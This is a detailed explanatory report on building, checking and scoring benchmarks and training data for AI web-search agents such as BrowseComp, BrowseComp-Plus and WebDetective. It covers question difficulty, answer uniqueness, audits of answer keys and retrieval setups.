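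Xia and colleagues' InfoSeek agent, built on a model with only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored 16.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 3.0% for the same base model trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The average number of searches per question rose from 1.4 to 8.2, so much of what the agent learned may have been to keep searching. The comparison may overstate the effect of the InfoSeek questions, because the agent also learned from recorded successful runs before its reinforcement learning.

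The same agent beat earlier agents of its size on all four older multi-hop sets tested, but its results on single-fact questions were mixed. On 2WikiMultihopQA it scored 52.0%, against 42.8% for the best of the others. Among the single-fact sets, it led on PopQA (48.0% against 45.2%), came just behind on Natural Questions (42.7% against 43.6%) and trailed on TriviaQA (57.1% against 61.5%). The improvement therefore seems less reliable on questions unlike those the agent trained on. But many of the earlier agents had trained on Natural Questions, which may have given them an advantage on single-fact questions.

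WebSailor's results look more general. The fairest comparison is with a WebDancer agent built on the same base model, Qwen-2.5-32B. WebSailor scored 10.5% on BrowseComp against WebDancer's 2.5%, and 53.2% on GAIA against 40.7%. The improvement is proportionally much larger on BrowseComp, but larger in percentage points on GAIA, whose questions are less like the ones WebSailor trained on. Li and colleagues call their lead on GAIA modest because the best earlier open agent, which used a stronger base model, had already reached 51.5%. They attribute the small lead to the many GAIA questions that require calculation. WebSailor also beat the other agents on a sample of 200 SimpleQA questions, so training on hard questions does not seem to have made it worse at easy ones. However, WebSailor and WebDancer differ in their training methods as well as their training questions, so the questions may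 not explain all of the improvement.

To isolate the effect of the training data, Tao and colleagues took 5,000 examples from each of four training sets. They trained the same base models to imitate each set of 5,000 separately, then tested the trained models on GAIA.

| Training questions | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebWalkerQA (walks along web links) | 32.0% | 38.8% | 45.6% |
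| MHQA (existing sets, mostly human-written) | 35.9% | 43.6% | 41.7% |
| E2HQA (simple questions made harder) | 39.8% | 44.6% | 45.6% |
| WebShaper | 43.6% | 45.6% | 53.3% |

WebShaper came first with all three models. The percentages fit the subset of 103 GAIA questions that Li and colleagues also used. If that was the subset, WebShaper led E2HQA by only one question in the middle column, and its lead with QwQ-32B was eight questions. Tao and colleagues found that a layered structure worked better than a plain chain with every base model. So the structure of the questions seems to matter, and the benefit carries over to a test that the agents did not train on. GAIA questions call for short answers, so the scores cannot show whether these agents also became better at other kinds of research.

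*DR Tulu 2*, which the research institute Ai2 released in December 2026, tested transfer more widely. Chen and colleagues built a system called DR-Anything that makes both the questions and the search engine for training. It starts from a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. An agent explores the collection from each seed and writes a question and a way to grade the answers. The system then predicts what an agent working on that question would search for, downloads the pages those searches find, and adds them to a local collection, so training needs no live web searches.

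The main reason for using a simulated search engine is cost. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, one training run can generate about 10 million queries. In the experiments, search fees came to $4,548 with the live web and $17.52 with the simulated engine, and the average time a run spent waiting for results fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. This made it practical to allow up to 150 tool calls in each attempt. Ai2 notes that some earlier open agents trained with as few as 10.

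Chen and colleagues found no sign that agents trained on a simulated search engine learn its quirks and then do badly on the real web. Accuracy on the live web rose from 27.5% to between 35% and 39% whether the agent had trained in simulation or with live searches. With the same training questions, agents did better when the simulation's collection included the predicted pages than when they could search only a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. Agents trained with a weaker retriever also searched more persistently and scored higher on the live web, perhaps because a good retriever returns the right page so readily that the agent never has to learn what to do when a query fails.

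The resulting model has 4 billion parameters and scores 44.6% on BrowseComp, not far below OpenAI's Deep Research in early 2025. Across ten benchmarks of general, financial and scientific research, it averages 49.3%, against 39.6% for the best earlier open agent of this kind. It comes within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, a model almost 100 times its size. Its results on the other nine benchmarks suggest that it learned more from training than the format of BrowseComp's questions.

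Chen and colleagues trained the model on more than BrowseComp-style questions. They started with general web search, then moved on to scientific literature and company filings, and the model's average score kept rising. Scores also improved on benchmarks outside the new domains, which suggests that some of the skill is general, though some of the improvement could have come from more training.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, the paper on the first version of DR Tulu, argues that training on easily checked short-answer questions does not extend to realistic tasks that call for a long, well-sourced report. Its method grades reports against criteria that change as the agent improves. To measure how much a model learns from inverted questions alone, a developer could train one copy on them and another on requests from real users for the same length of time,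 then test both copies on both kinds of task.

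## Checking that a question is hard, solvable and has one answer

The writer of the barnacle question knows that one paper fits the clues, but not whether someone could find it in two minutes, whether anyone could find it at all, or whether a second paper also fits. BrowseComp's question writers mostly checked that the answers were not too easy to find. A question with a wrong reference answer can pass these checks because nobody finds the answer the writer expects.

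### The difficulty checks

According to InfoQ, the question writers ran five different Google searches for each question and confirmed that the answer did not appear on the first page of results. This check takes a few minutes and catches clues that lead straight to the answer, such as the name of the island in the barnacle paper.

The check depends on which queries the writer thinks of. Suppose there are 50 sensible queries for the barnacle question and only one brings up the paper. Five queries chosen at random would include that one 10% of the time, whereas an agent that makes dozens of searches has a good chance of finding the paper. Chen and colleagues found with BrowseComp-Plus that even good retrievers do badly with questions this long, so pasting in the whole question adds little.

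Search rankings also vary, so a question could pass a search check once and fail it later. Allabadi and colleagues got a different ranking each time they submitted the same query, so their agent repeats every query and keeps the pages that come up most often. BrowseComp-ZH's writers tried three keyword combinations per question on each of three search engines (Baidu, Bing and Google), and revised any question whose answer appeared on the first page of results.

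Next, BrowseComp's writers confirmed that GPT-4o with and without browsing, OpenAI's o1, and an early version of Deep Research could not solve the question. Testing without browsing can catch questions that models can answer from memory, and testing with browsing may reveal a route to the answer that the writer overlooked. BrowseComp-ZH had a looser rule. Its writers revised a question only if both GPT-4o and DeepSeek, using web search, consistently found the answer with little effort.

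Accounts differ on how strictly OpenAI enforced the ten-minute limit. InfoQ describes it as an aim, while Allabadi and colleagues write that the question writers made sure another person could not answer within that time. According to Galileo (2026), a software company's blog, questions that people solved more than 40% of the time went back for revision.

Testing by a second person helped BrowseComp-ZH find easy questions that its other checks had missed. Its writers removed 76 questions that had been through the search-engine and model checks because another person could answer them with only a search engine. The result depends on who does the testing, since a marine biologist might recognize the barnacle paper at once. Ten minutes of a person's time is also a poor measure of how hard a question is for an agent. If a question takes a person an hour only because they have to open 60 similar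 pages, an agent may find it easy.

A question still unsolved after ten minutes may be hard or impossible, so Zhou and colleagues kept such a question only if it was logical and its answer was verifiable.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Questions selected this way are hard for the models in the trial, but they may be much easier for later models. The finished version of Deep Research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, according to Weights & Biases, although the benchmark included only questions that an early version had failed. OpenAI had trained the model specifically for this kind of task, which probably explains much of the difference.

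Chance may also explain some of it. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 draft questions. Removing the questions it solves on one try leaves about 500, but it would solve about 250 of those on a second try. The results for o1 suggest that something like this happened. Questions were kept only if o1 also failed them, yet it scored nearly 10% on the finished set without web access.

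The selection also makes comparisons between models slightly unfair, because it removes questions that OpenAI's models could solve but keeps those that only another company's model could have solved. An equally capable model from another company should therefore score a little higher.

The bigger problem for test builders is that keeping only the questions models fail concentrates errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and the models in the trial solve 70% of the other 970. The trial leaves 291 sound questions and all 30 bad ones, because a model that finds the true answer to a bad question appears to have failed. The error rate rises from 3% to 9%. If the models solve 90% of the sound questions, only 97 of those remain, and the error rate reaches 24%. Using better models therefore makes the selection stricter but leaves a less reliable set. Impossible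 questions survive for the same reason, as do many questions with several answers.

*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a medical search agent, uses the opposite rule and keeps a question only if one model reaches the reference answer on every repeated run and several different models reach it too. A wrong reference answer can pass this check only if every model makes the same mistake as the question's author. But the rule also removes most of the hard questions, since an agent that solves a question half the time has a 6% chance of getting it right four times in a row.

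*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful procedure to make training questions. One model searches for another entity that fits the question. A second, strong model tries to solve the question from scratch, and the question passes only if this model reaches the reference answer with clear support from sources. Another model then tries the question to measure its difficulty. If it succeeds in a few steps, the software weakens or replaces the clues that were easy to search. If it fails, the software labels the question "hard" but also sends it back for another check that it is solvable and has one answer. A benchmark should also recheck the questions that models fail. However, a benchmark built this way can only include questions that the strong model has solved at least once.

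OpenAI did a similar review after building BrowseComp. Deep Research failed some questions in all 64 attempts, but when OpenAI gave it the reference answers, it could find supporting evidence for most of them. Those questions therefore have answers that fit but are hard to find. The review does not show that each question has only one answer, because the model would have found the same evidence even if a second answer also fitted.

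### How many clues make an answer unique

The number of clues a question needs depends on how many candidates there are. Take 60,000 marine biology papers again, this time with three invented clues that are true of 1 paper in 20, 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. If the clues are independent, the expected number of papers that fit all three by accident is

60,000 × 1/20 × 1/30 × 1/50 = 2

Each paper has a 1 in 30,000 chance of fitting, so the chance that none of them does is

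(1 − 1/30,000)^60,000 ≈ e⁻² = 14%

In general, if λ is the expected number of accidental matches, the intended answer is unique with probability e^−λ. More clues help quickly:

| Clues | Accidental matches (λ) | Chance of a unique answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20, 1 in 30, 1 in 50 | 2 | 14% |
| The same, plus one true of 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| The same, plus two true of 1 in 10 | 0.02 | 98% |

So a question with three clues that each sound quite specific would usually have more than one answer. Even with four clues, about 180 questions in a set of 1,000 would have this fault.

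The formula can also estimate λ from the share of questions that have only one answer. To find BrowseComp-ZH questions with a second answer, Zhou and colleagues ran several AI systems on each question that had survived the ten-minute trial. Annotators rejected a question if any system's answer fitted the clues but differed from the reference answer, and they kept 72% of the questions. Setting e^−λ to 0.72 gives a λ of about 0.33, or about one accidental match for every three questions. Adding an independent clue that only 1 in 10 candidates fit would have raised the share of questions with one answer to about 97%. These estimates are rough, since some questions have much looser clues than others and the annotators could only catch a second answer if one of the systems had proposed it. An agent released later may find valid answers that those systems missed, and be marked wrong for them.

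When clues depend on each other, as the island and the fishing cooperative did, the share that matters for each new clue is its share among the candidates that already fit the earlier ones:

λ = N × P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × P(c₃ | c₁, c₂) × …

Here N is the number of candidates. Suppose the fourth clue is true of 1 in 10 papers overall, but of half the papers that fit the first three clues. Then λ falls from 2 to 1 instead of 0.2, and the chance of a unique answer is 37% instead of 82%. If the first three clues imply the fourth, the fourth removes no candidates. Dependence can also help the writer, because a clue that is rarely true of papers that fit the others removes more candidates than its overall share suggests.

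The candidates can also be related, which is easier to overlook. The barnacle paper may have three companion papers from the same fieldwork, with the same authors, the same island and the same thanks to the fishing cooperative. Clues about these details rule out nearly all of the other 60,000 papers but none of these three. The formula treats every paper as a random draw, so it could give a 98% chance of a unique answer when four papers fit. Sequels, seasons of a TV series and siblings cause the same problem. The writer has to compare the answer with the most similar candidates one by one and add a clue that rules them out, such as something the barnacle paper measured and the other three did not.

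A question can also identify exactly one thing and still have several answers. *CocoonBench* (2026), a multilingual search test, states the two requirements separately:

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ = {x*} and F({x*}) = {a*}

Cᵢ is the set of things that fit clue i, x* is the only thing that fits every clue, and F gives what the question asks about x*. If the clues lead to a single violinist and the question asks which orchestra she used to play in, the question meets the first requirement because only one person fits every clue. It fails the second if she used to play in two orchestras, because it then has two answers.

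In *CocoonBench*'s example of a film with three clues, removing one clue leaves two films that fit, so that clue is necessary. Many questions have more clues than they need, and an agent can ignore the spare ones, as *FORT-Searcher* (2026), a paper on making training questions without shortcuts, also notes. In the table's five-clue question, leaving out one of the 1-in-10 clues still gives an 82% chance that only one paper fits. Spare clues therefore make a single answer more likely, but they also let the agent skip some of the checking. They still seem worth including in a test, because a second valid answer can make the score wrong.

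### The human trial

OpenAI also had people try the questions without seeing the answers. They had up to two hours per question, and none of them worked on questions they had written. Weights & Biases reports that they attempted 1,255 questions and solved 29.2% (about 366), meaning they gave an answer. Of those answers, 86.4% (about 317) matched the reference and about 50 did not. *LiveBrowseComp* later found a similar solve rate (30%) with a different group.

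The 317 matches are good evidence that those questions are solvable, because the writer started from the answer and the solver reached it starting from the question. They are weaker evidence that the answer is unique, since both people may have stopped at the first one that fitted. Only about a quarter of BrowseComp's reference answers have this independent human support. The nearly 890 unsolved questions could be hard, impossible or wrong, and the trial does not show which.

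The 50 mismatches are harder to interpret, because the solver may have made a mistake, the reference answer may be wrong, or both answers may fit. If the reference answer were wrong every time and the same share applied to the whole benchmark, 14% of its answers would be wrong, and an agent that always found the correct answer would score 86%. That is unlikely, because GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 92.2%, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. Unless it matched some wrong reference answers by luck, by making the same mistake as the question writer, or by having seen the answer key, at most 7.8% of the reference answers can be wrong. Most of the mismatches were therefore probably the solvers' mistakes, unless wrong reference answers were unusually common among the questions people could solve.

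### Audits of the reference answers

In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked directly for errors in a random sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Their software splits a question into separate checks, roughly one per clue, and labels each check for a proposed answer as supported, contradicted or not found. People then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed errors in ten questions, or 5%.

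Zhao and colleagues looked for bad clues by examining cases where a model gave the reference answer but at least one check failed. One question treated two people with the same name as one person. They looked for questions with several answers by running the agent repeatedly to see whether different answers passed every check. One such question asked for a player's previous team, but the player had been on more than one.

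The simplest reading of a 5% error rate is that no agent can honestly score above 95%. But a flawed question doesn't always cost a point. In the case of the shared name, the model had given the reference answer despite the bad clue. If a question has several valid answers, an agent might also happen to choose the one in the key. A better estimate of the ceiling is

ceiling = 1 − w − m(1 − 1/k)

where w is the share of questions whose reference answer is wrong, and m is the share with k equally good answers of which the key accepts only one. The formula assumes that the agent picks among the good answers at random. If 3% of the questions have a wrong answer and another 2% have two good answers, the ceiling is 96%.

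With ten errors in 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 5% error rate runs from about 2% to 9%. The true rate is probably higher than 5%, because people reviewed only the questions that the software flagged. The search for bad clues would miss a question if no model ever proposed its reference answer. The original BrowseComp probably has more errors than BrowseComp-Plus, whose annotators had already confirmed that documents supported each clue and dropped 175 of 1,005 questions, mostly for lack of evidence.

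These annotators checked whether the intended answer fits, but not whether another answer also does. Other benchmarks have the same gap. For *LAKEQA*, Wang and colleagues had at least four people review each task, and one with or working towards a PhD confirmed that the evidence on file determines a single answer. This check would miss a second answer in a document outside that evidence. In *EvoBrowseComp*, two experts independently judge whether the facts match their sources, whether the question is unambiguous and whether the answer follows from the facts, then discuss any disagreement.

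Looking for a second valid answer is laborious because wrong answers are often nearly right. Zhao and colleagues examined five wrong answers from each of two models. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers passed 43% of the checks, and Gemini 3 Flash's passed 81%. A single clue may decide whether an answer is wrong or a valid alternative. The software's labels agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time, but each answer needed about 12 checks with GPT-5-mini. If mistakes are independent, the software would label all 12 correctly for only about two answers in three, so people still have to confirm what it finds.

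*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing questions to a fixed corpus of 553 million documents and puts more effort into looking for second answers. An auditor agent checks every clue and searches for other answers, a "hunter" agent searches again, and a third agent checks what the hunter found. One of the researchers then reviews the results. The agents can rule out another answer only with a document showing which clue it fails. If they find no evidence either way, the question cannot pass.

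Only 37 of the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions that made it into the final set kept their original wording. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues reworded 15, narrowed 17, removed a clue from 10 and corrected the answer to one. Some changes corrected real mistakes, such as a clue that called a prime minister a head of state. Others were needed only because the new corpus lacked evidence, so the share of changed questions is not an error rate. Even this procedure can't prove that an answer is unique, because that would require checking all 553 million documents.

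An audit takes less work if it covers only the questions where a strong agent gave a confident answer that was marked wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test on long documents, took this approach because errors in the answer key concentrate among these questions. After the review, about 95 questions remained on which a capable system disagreed with the key but the reviewers could not show that the key was wrong. This approach is an efficient way to repair a test, but measuring the overall error rate requires a full check of a random sample.

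BrowseComp's top scores are now close enough to the maximum for faulty questions to matter. If about 5% of its questions are faulty in a way that makes even the best agent lose the point, they would account for almost two thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining errors. A lead of one or two points could then come from how two agents happen to answer those questions. The first questions to recheck are those on which several strong agents give the same answer and it differs from the answer key.

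## How much of the route the question gives away

A question can pass every check for difficulty and uniqueness even if its wording tells the agent much of how to find the answer. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to most multi-hop tests. They argue that older questions spell out the steps and BrowseComp's questions list enough attributes to identify the answer, so agents only have to carry out a plan or filter candidates, without working out which connections matter. Their benchmark, WebDetective, released in 2025, has 200 questions without such hints.

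### One fact asked in three ways

Lena Orvik is an invented painter, born in the invented town of Tarnvik. No page states her birthplace directly, but her page lists a twin brother, Jonas. His page gives his birthplace as the Sandmo maternity home, and the home's page places it in Tarnvik. The answer to all three questions below is Tarnvik.

| Form | Question |
|---|---|
| Path hint | Which town has the maternity home where the twin brother of the painter Lena Orvik was born? |
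| Specification hint | Which town has a herring museum, a church rebuilt after a fire in the 1890s, and a former mayor who swam the English Channel? |
| Hint-free | In which town was the painter Lena Orvik born? |

Song and colleagues describe the route as a chain of pages, v₀ → v₁ → … → vₙ, that runs from a starting page to the answer. Each link rests on one piece of evidence, and a reasoning function R turns the evidence into an answer. In the Orvik example, R is the inference that twins are normally born in the same place. A hint h is anything in the question that reveals R or "fingerprints" the answer, which gives three cases:

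- path hint: h = Encode(R)
- specification hint: h = {s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}, a set of constraints that together fit only the answer
- hint-free: h = ∅

With the path hint, the agent does three lookups in a fixed order. With the specification hint, it has to find a clue that a search tool can handle. With the hint-free question, it has to realise that a twin's birthplace would give the answer. Orvik's page might also link to her school, her gallery and her husband, and nothing in the question singles out her brother.

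A hint-free question differs in that it names a page to start from and leaves out everything between that page and the answer. The third definition can't be literally true, because "the town where Lena Orvik was born" also fits exactly one town, as it must if the question has one answer.

Song and colleagues put HotpotQA in the first group and BrowseComp and WebShaper in the second, but many questions belong in both. The machine-made lighthouse question, for example, still gave the order of the steps after the software had blurred the names. For *VistaHop* (2026), a search test with images, the question-writing prompt includes instructions not to give away the reasoning path but to describe entities by their attributes, which replaces one kind of hint with the other. *SearchEyes* (2026), which generates questions for agents that also search with images, includes a hint about the subject area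 of one randomly chosen step.

### Blocking the direct route

WebDetective starts from ordinary questions that name the Wikipedia page containing the answer. If Orvik's page linked to Tarnvik, for example, the software would remove that link and look for the shortest other path. It uses breadth-first search, which checks every page one link from the start, then every page two links away, and so on until it reaches the answer. It keeps the sentence supporting each link as evidence.

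Most paths found this way are useless. Orvik's page might link to her country's page, and that page to Tarnvik, but this would show nothing about where she was born. The software therefore puts the question q and the evidence E to a language model, Qwen3-235B, and keeps the question only if

LM(q) ≠ answer

LM(q, E) = answer

LM(q, E without eᵢ) ≠ answer, for every piece of evidence eᵢ

The first check removes questions that the model can answer from memory. The second removes paths that do not establish the answer, and the third removes paths with a hop the model doesn't need. Checking the Orvik question would take five calls to the model, three of them for the third check.

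Two researchers then reviewed about 450 questions that had passed and kept 200. They rejected questions whose evidence was irrelevant or had logical gaps, and questions whose wording hinted at the intermediate steps. About 86% of the final questions need only two or three hops.

Removing one link does not force an agent to follow the chain, because a list of artists from Tarnvik might also include Orvik. The agent therefore works in a closed copy of Wikipedia that hides the entities on the chain according to the rule

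vᵢ is discoverable ⟺ the agent has visited the page of vᵢ₋₁

The agent can discover Jonas only from Lena's page, Sandmo only from Jonas's page, and Tarnvik only from Sandmo's. The pages it visited therefore show how far along the chain it got. But the masking seems to leave some other routes open. Song and colleagues describe how an agent could identify an album from a band's discography instead of from a single, as the reference path does.

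### Scoring the evidence and the answer separately

An agent that never found Jonas and one that read all the pages but named the wrong town both score zero on pass rate. WebDetective first tests for *knowledge sufficiency*, meaning whether the agent had all the evidence it needed. A piece of evidence counts if the agent visited the page that contains it, or if the underlying model can supply the fact when asked for it separately, for example by completing "Jonas Orvik was born at ___". The agent also passes if a judge model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited, whatever route it took.

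The next two scores depend on whether the agent answered or refused. Let S be the number of questions on which it had enough evidence, I the number on which it did not, A the number it answered, and R the number it refused. Song and colleagues define each score as an F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

use of evidence = 2 × (correct answers with enough evidence) / (S + A)

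appropriate refusal = 2 × (refusals without enough evidence) / (I + R)

They combine the two into a generation score:

generation score = ½ × (use of evidence + appropriate refusal) × S / (S + I)

The last factor is meant to stop an agent from scoring well by barely searching and refusing almost every question, but it only partly works. An agent that gathered enough evidence on 59% of the questions and then refused all of them would have a generation score of 17%, higher than 15 of the 25 tested models. The separate scores are more informative than the combined one.

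*AgentHop* (2026), a set of 1,011 questions about networks of scientific citations, also separates the quality of an agent's reasoning from its success in finding evidence, using a conversion rate. The labelled documents that Chen and colleagues added to BrowseComp let researchers check whether an agent had found what it needed.

### What 25 models found and what they answered

Song and colleagues gave each of 25 models up to 40 tool calls and 32,000 tokens of working text per question. OpenAI's o3-Pro had the highest pass rate, 56.0%, followed by o3 with 53.5% and GPT-5 and Grok-4 with 50.5% each. The lowest rate was 12.5%. With 200 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about seven points, so the order of the top four could easily be due to chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

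The models were much better at gathering evidence. GPT-5 had enough for 79% of the questions. The published percentages imply these counts for five of the models:

| Model | Questions with enough evidence | Correct with enough evidence | Correct without enough evidence | Refusals | Refusals without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 88 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| o3-Pro | 142 | 83 | 29 | 6 | 3 |
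| Claude Opus 4.1 | 148 | 75 | 14 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 145 | 41 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 109 | 18 | 9 | 124 | 58 |

Qwen3-235B gathered enough evidence almost as often as Claude Opus 4.1 but turned it into a correct answer only 28% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude. Better search would therefore do little for Qwen3. o3-Pro beat GPT-5 because it gave more correct answers without the full evidence. If only answers with enough evidence counted, GPT-5 would lead 88 to 83, although this gap is also too small to mean much.

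Agents sometimes answer correctly without finding enough evidence because they sensibly combine search with memory. For example, an agent may find Jonas's page and already know where the family lived. Song and colleagues add such cases to the knowledge sufficiency rate to get a separate search score, but only if the agent searched and took no more hops than the reference path. About 14 of o3-Pro's 29 correct answers without enough evidence qualify. GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case, with enough evidence for 32 questions but 48 correct answers. The memory check used only Qwen3-235B, so it could not remove questions that other models can answer from memory but Qwen3-235B cannot.

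The gap between finding evidence and using it is probably smaller than it looks. An agent might open Orvik's page, overlook her brother and give up. If its model could have supplied Jonas's birthplace and Sandmo's location when asked, the agent is counted as having enough evidence but failing to use it. It actually failed to see the route, and hint-free questions are supposed to test whether an agent can do that.

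To examine these failures, Song and colleagues asked each model the question again with only the useful pages it had visited. If the model still failed, they called this forgetting, because it had not supplied facts that it could recall separately. If it now succeeded, they concluded that the clutter of the original search had misled it. Averaged over all models, the rate of forgetting was about ten points higher than the rate of failure from clutter. The strongest models mostly failed more often from clutter. For GPT-5, forgetting affected 18% of the questions for which it had enough evidence, and clutter affected 33%. Clutter also caused more failures than forgetting for Grok-4, o3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. These models might benefit more from better context management than from better recall.

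Song and colleagues tried this with a scaffold called EvidenceLoop. It stores each finding under an identifier, passes short summaries to the next search round, and accepts an answer only if the stored sources support every claim behind it. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate rose from 20% to 25%, a difference of ten questions. EvidenceLoop ran three agents in parallel for up to three rounds, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

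The models with the highest pass rates rarely refused to answer. GPT-5 lacked evidence on 42 questions and refused only two of them. Doubao-1.6-Flash had the best refusal score, 54%, but it refused 62% of all the questions. Refusing the same number at random would have scored 52% on average, and refusing every question would have scored 63%, so its result hardly shows that it could tell when it lacked evidence.

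Song and colleagues suggest that current models may have to trade skill at combining evidence for willingness to refuse. Grok-4 is a counterexample, with the highest score for use of evidence (56%) and a refusal score of 38%. GPT-5 had the same pass rate but a refusal score of only 9%.

### Whether the hints make the difference

Song and colleagues conclude that today's systems are good at following a given route but fail when they have to find one. Their experiment can't show this, because they asked each question in only one form. A direct test would ask all 200 questions in all three forms, using the same closed copy of Wikipedia. If path hints raised GPT-5's pass rate from 50% to 90%, finding the route would be its main problem, whereas a rise to only 55% would mean the main problem was something else, perhaps combining the facts.

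WebDetective began with questions that Wikipedia answers directly, so on the open web an agent with an ordinary search engine could often answer them in one step. The masking makes them hard, but it also makes the test environment misleading. If a painter's own page on the real web gives no birthplace and several searches find none, the fact may well be unavailable and it is often reasonable to stop, but in the masked copy stopping is always a mistake. Song and colleagues describe agents that found a person's brother, did not open his page, and declared that no more information existed. This is poor searching anywhere, but agents that have learned from the real web may be too quick to give up when obvious facts are missing.

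Some real questions do resemble the masked ones. For example, a biographer who finds no record of a minor painter's birth may have to infer the birthplace from a sibling's. Agents also seem to have trouble with pages that they have no reason to search for by name. *DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decisive page is often not named in the question and is frequently only one hyperlink away from a page the agent has already retrieved. The paper's add-on uses the links on retrieved pages without extra searches. Averaged over four agents, it raised the share of exactly correct answers by 4.0 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.4 points on HotpotQA. These gains are modest, but both question sets supposedly give the path away, so path hints evidently leave some of the route for the agent to find.

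BrowseComp's clues leave even more of the route for the agent to find, since it has to work out where to start, as with the rowers in the ferry question. "Filtering" describes the work fairly only once the agent has a manageable list. The clues help more when the agent has a proposed answer to check against them. The Orvik question has no such clues, so an agent that guesses Tarnvik can confirm the guess only by finding the chain that leads to it.

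Such clues are also not as rare in real use as claimed, because people describe things by their attributes when they have forgotten the name. *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) examines 1,000 requests from a website where people ask strangers to identify films they once saw. The requests describe scenes and characters, where the person watched the film, and what they have already tried. *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (Kannappan, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 573 questions about things the question writers had struggled to name. A search engine alone answered 4% of them, the best AI system of early 2025 answered 56%, and people answered 98%.

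In OpenAI's human trial of BrowseComp, the figure was only 29%. Much of this difference comes from selection. Kannappan and colleagues kept a question only if a second person found the answer or, once shown it, could explain their own mistake. OpenAI's writers looked for questions that a second person could not answer quickly. BrowseComp's questions resemble these everyday requests in form but are much harder than most of them.

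Real requests are also less reliable. An earlier analysis cited by Arguello and colleagues found a false memory, such as the wrong actor, in 240 (9%) of 2,755 questions about half-remembered websites, films, books and songs. An agent can do well on BrowseComp by rejecting any candidate that fails one clue, but doing so with these requests would sometimes rule out the right answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a search competition in which genuine film requests were harder on average than requests written by language models. The competitors ranked Wikipedia articles rather than running full web-browsing agents, but the result suggests that tidy, machine-written descriptions make a test too easy.

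A benchmark could include one false clue per question, but this would make it much harder to ensure a single answer. Take the earlier example of 60,000 papers and five independent clues, true of 1 paper in 20, 30, 50, 10 and 10. The expected number of other papers that fit all five is 0.02. If any one of the clues might be false, every paper that fits at least four becomes a possible answer, and the expected number rises to

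0.02 × (1 + 19 + 29 + 49 + 9 + 9) = 2.3

The chance of a unique answer falls from 98% to about 10%. To make up for this, the question writer would have to add clues or tell the agent which details the person asking is unsure of.

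## Separating the model from its search engine and search budget

A score on the live web depends on the model, the search engine it uses and how many searches it may make. In Chen and colleagues' tests for BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a simple keyword retriever, 59.9% with Google's search service and 70.1% with a better retriever. OpenAI's older o3 scored 63.5% with the better retriever, so it would have ranked above GPT-5 if GPT-5 had been tested only with Google.

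Testers can't correct for this on the live web, because search companies don't publish how they rank pages and may change the ranking at any time. The pages also change. A question becomes easier when somebody writes an article about its answer, and may become impossible when the only page that supports a clue disappears. BrowseComp-Plus (Chen et al., first released in August 2025 and published in final form at ACL 2026) gives every agent the same documents and lets the tester choose the retriever, so testers can change one part at a time.

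### From 1,266 questions to 830

BrowseComp comes with answers but no supporting pages. To find such pages, Chen and colleagues gave o3 each question with its answer and had it search the web for evidence. The model returned a table listing each clue, the address of a page that supports it, and the supporting text. The researchers then checked these tables, dropping some questions at each step.

| Step | Questions lost | Questions left |
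|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | | 1,266 |
| o3 supplies evidence for the answer | 124 | 1,142 |
| Software downloads every page that o3 listed | 137 | 1,005 |
| People confirm the evidence for every clue | 175 | 830 |

Fourteen university students spent more than 400 hours on the last step. For each clue, they marked the exact passage that supports it. If the pages from o3 were not enough, they searched for better ones for at least 20 minutes before giving up on the question. When they compared samples of their work, they agreed over 80% of the time. They also removed 42 distance questions that required Google Maps, and 13 questions with an ambiguous answer or several valid ones.

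To collect the hard negatives, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and software downloaded up to 100 Google results for each query. For the barnacle question, one query might be "Which marine biologists have published novels?" Its results would match one clue and usually none of the others.

This procedure keeps only questions whose evidence o3 could find when it knew the answer, and whose pages software could download as text. Questions that depend on a map, a video or a website that blocks downloads were probably removed. The 830 remaining questions are therefore likely to be easier than the full set for an agent that reads text, and should contain fewer errors. GPT-5's 70.1% corresponds to 582 correct answers. Its score on the full set would have been 46% if it had failed all 436 missing questions, and 80% if it had solved them all. Neither extreme is likely, since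 some questions were removed only because o3 made a formatting mistake or invented a web address.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that o3 may have favoured pages it finds easily, although the students replaced many of its choices. Some documents in the corpus probably contain useful evidence that nobody has labelled.

### Whether one query is enough

Labelled evidence let Chen and colleagues test whether a single search could answer these questions. They used each complete question as a query and measured how much of its evidence the retriever returned.

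| Retriever | In the top 5 results | In the top 100 | In the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% |

BM25, a standard keyword method from the 1990s, looks for words that the query and the document share, and gives rare words more weight. In the version that *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* describes, the weight of a word is

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

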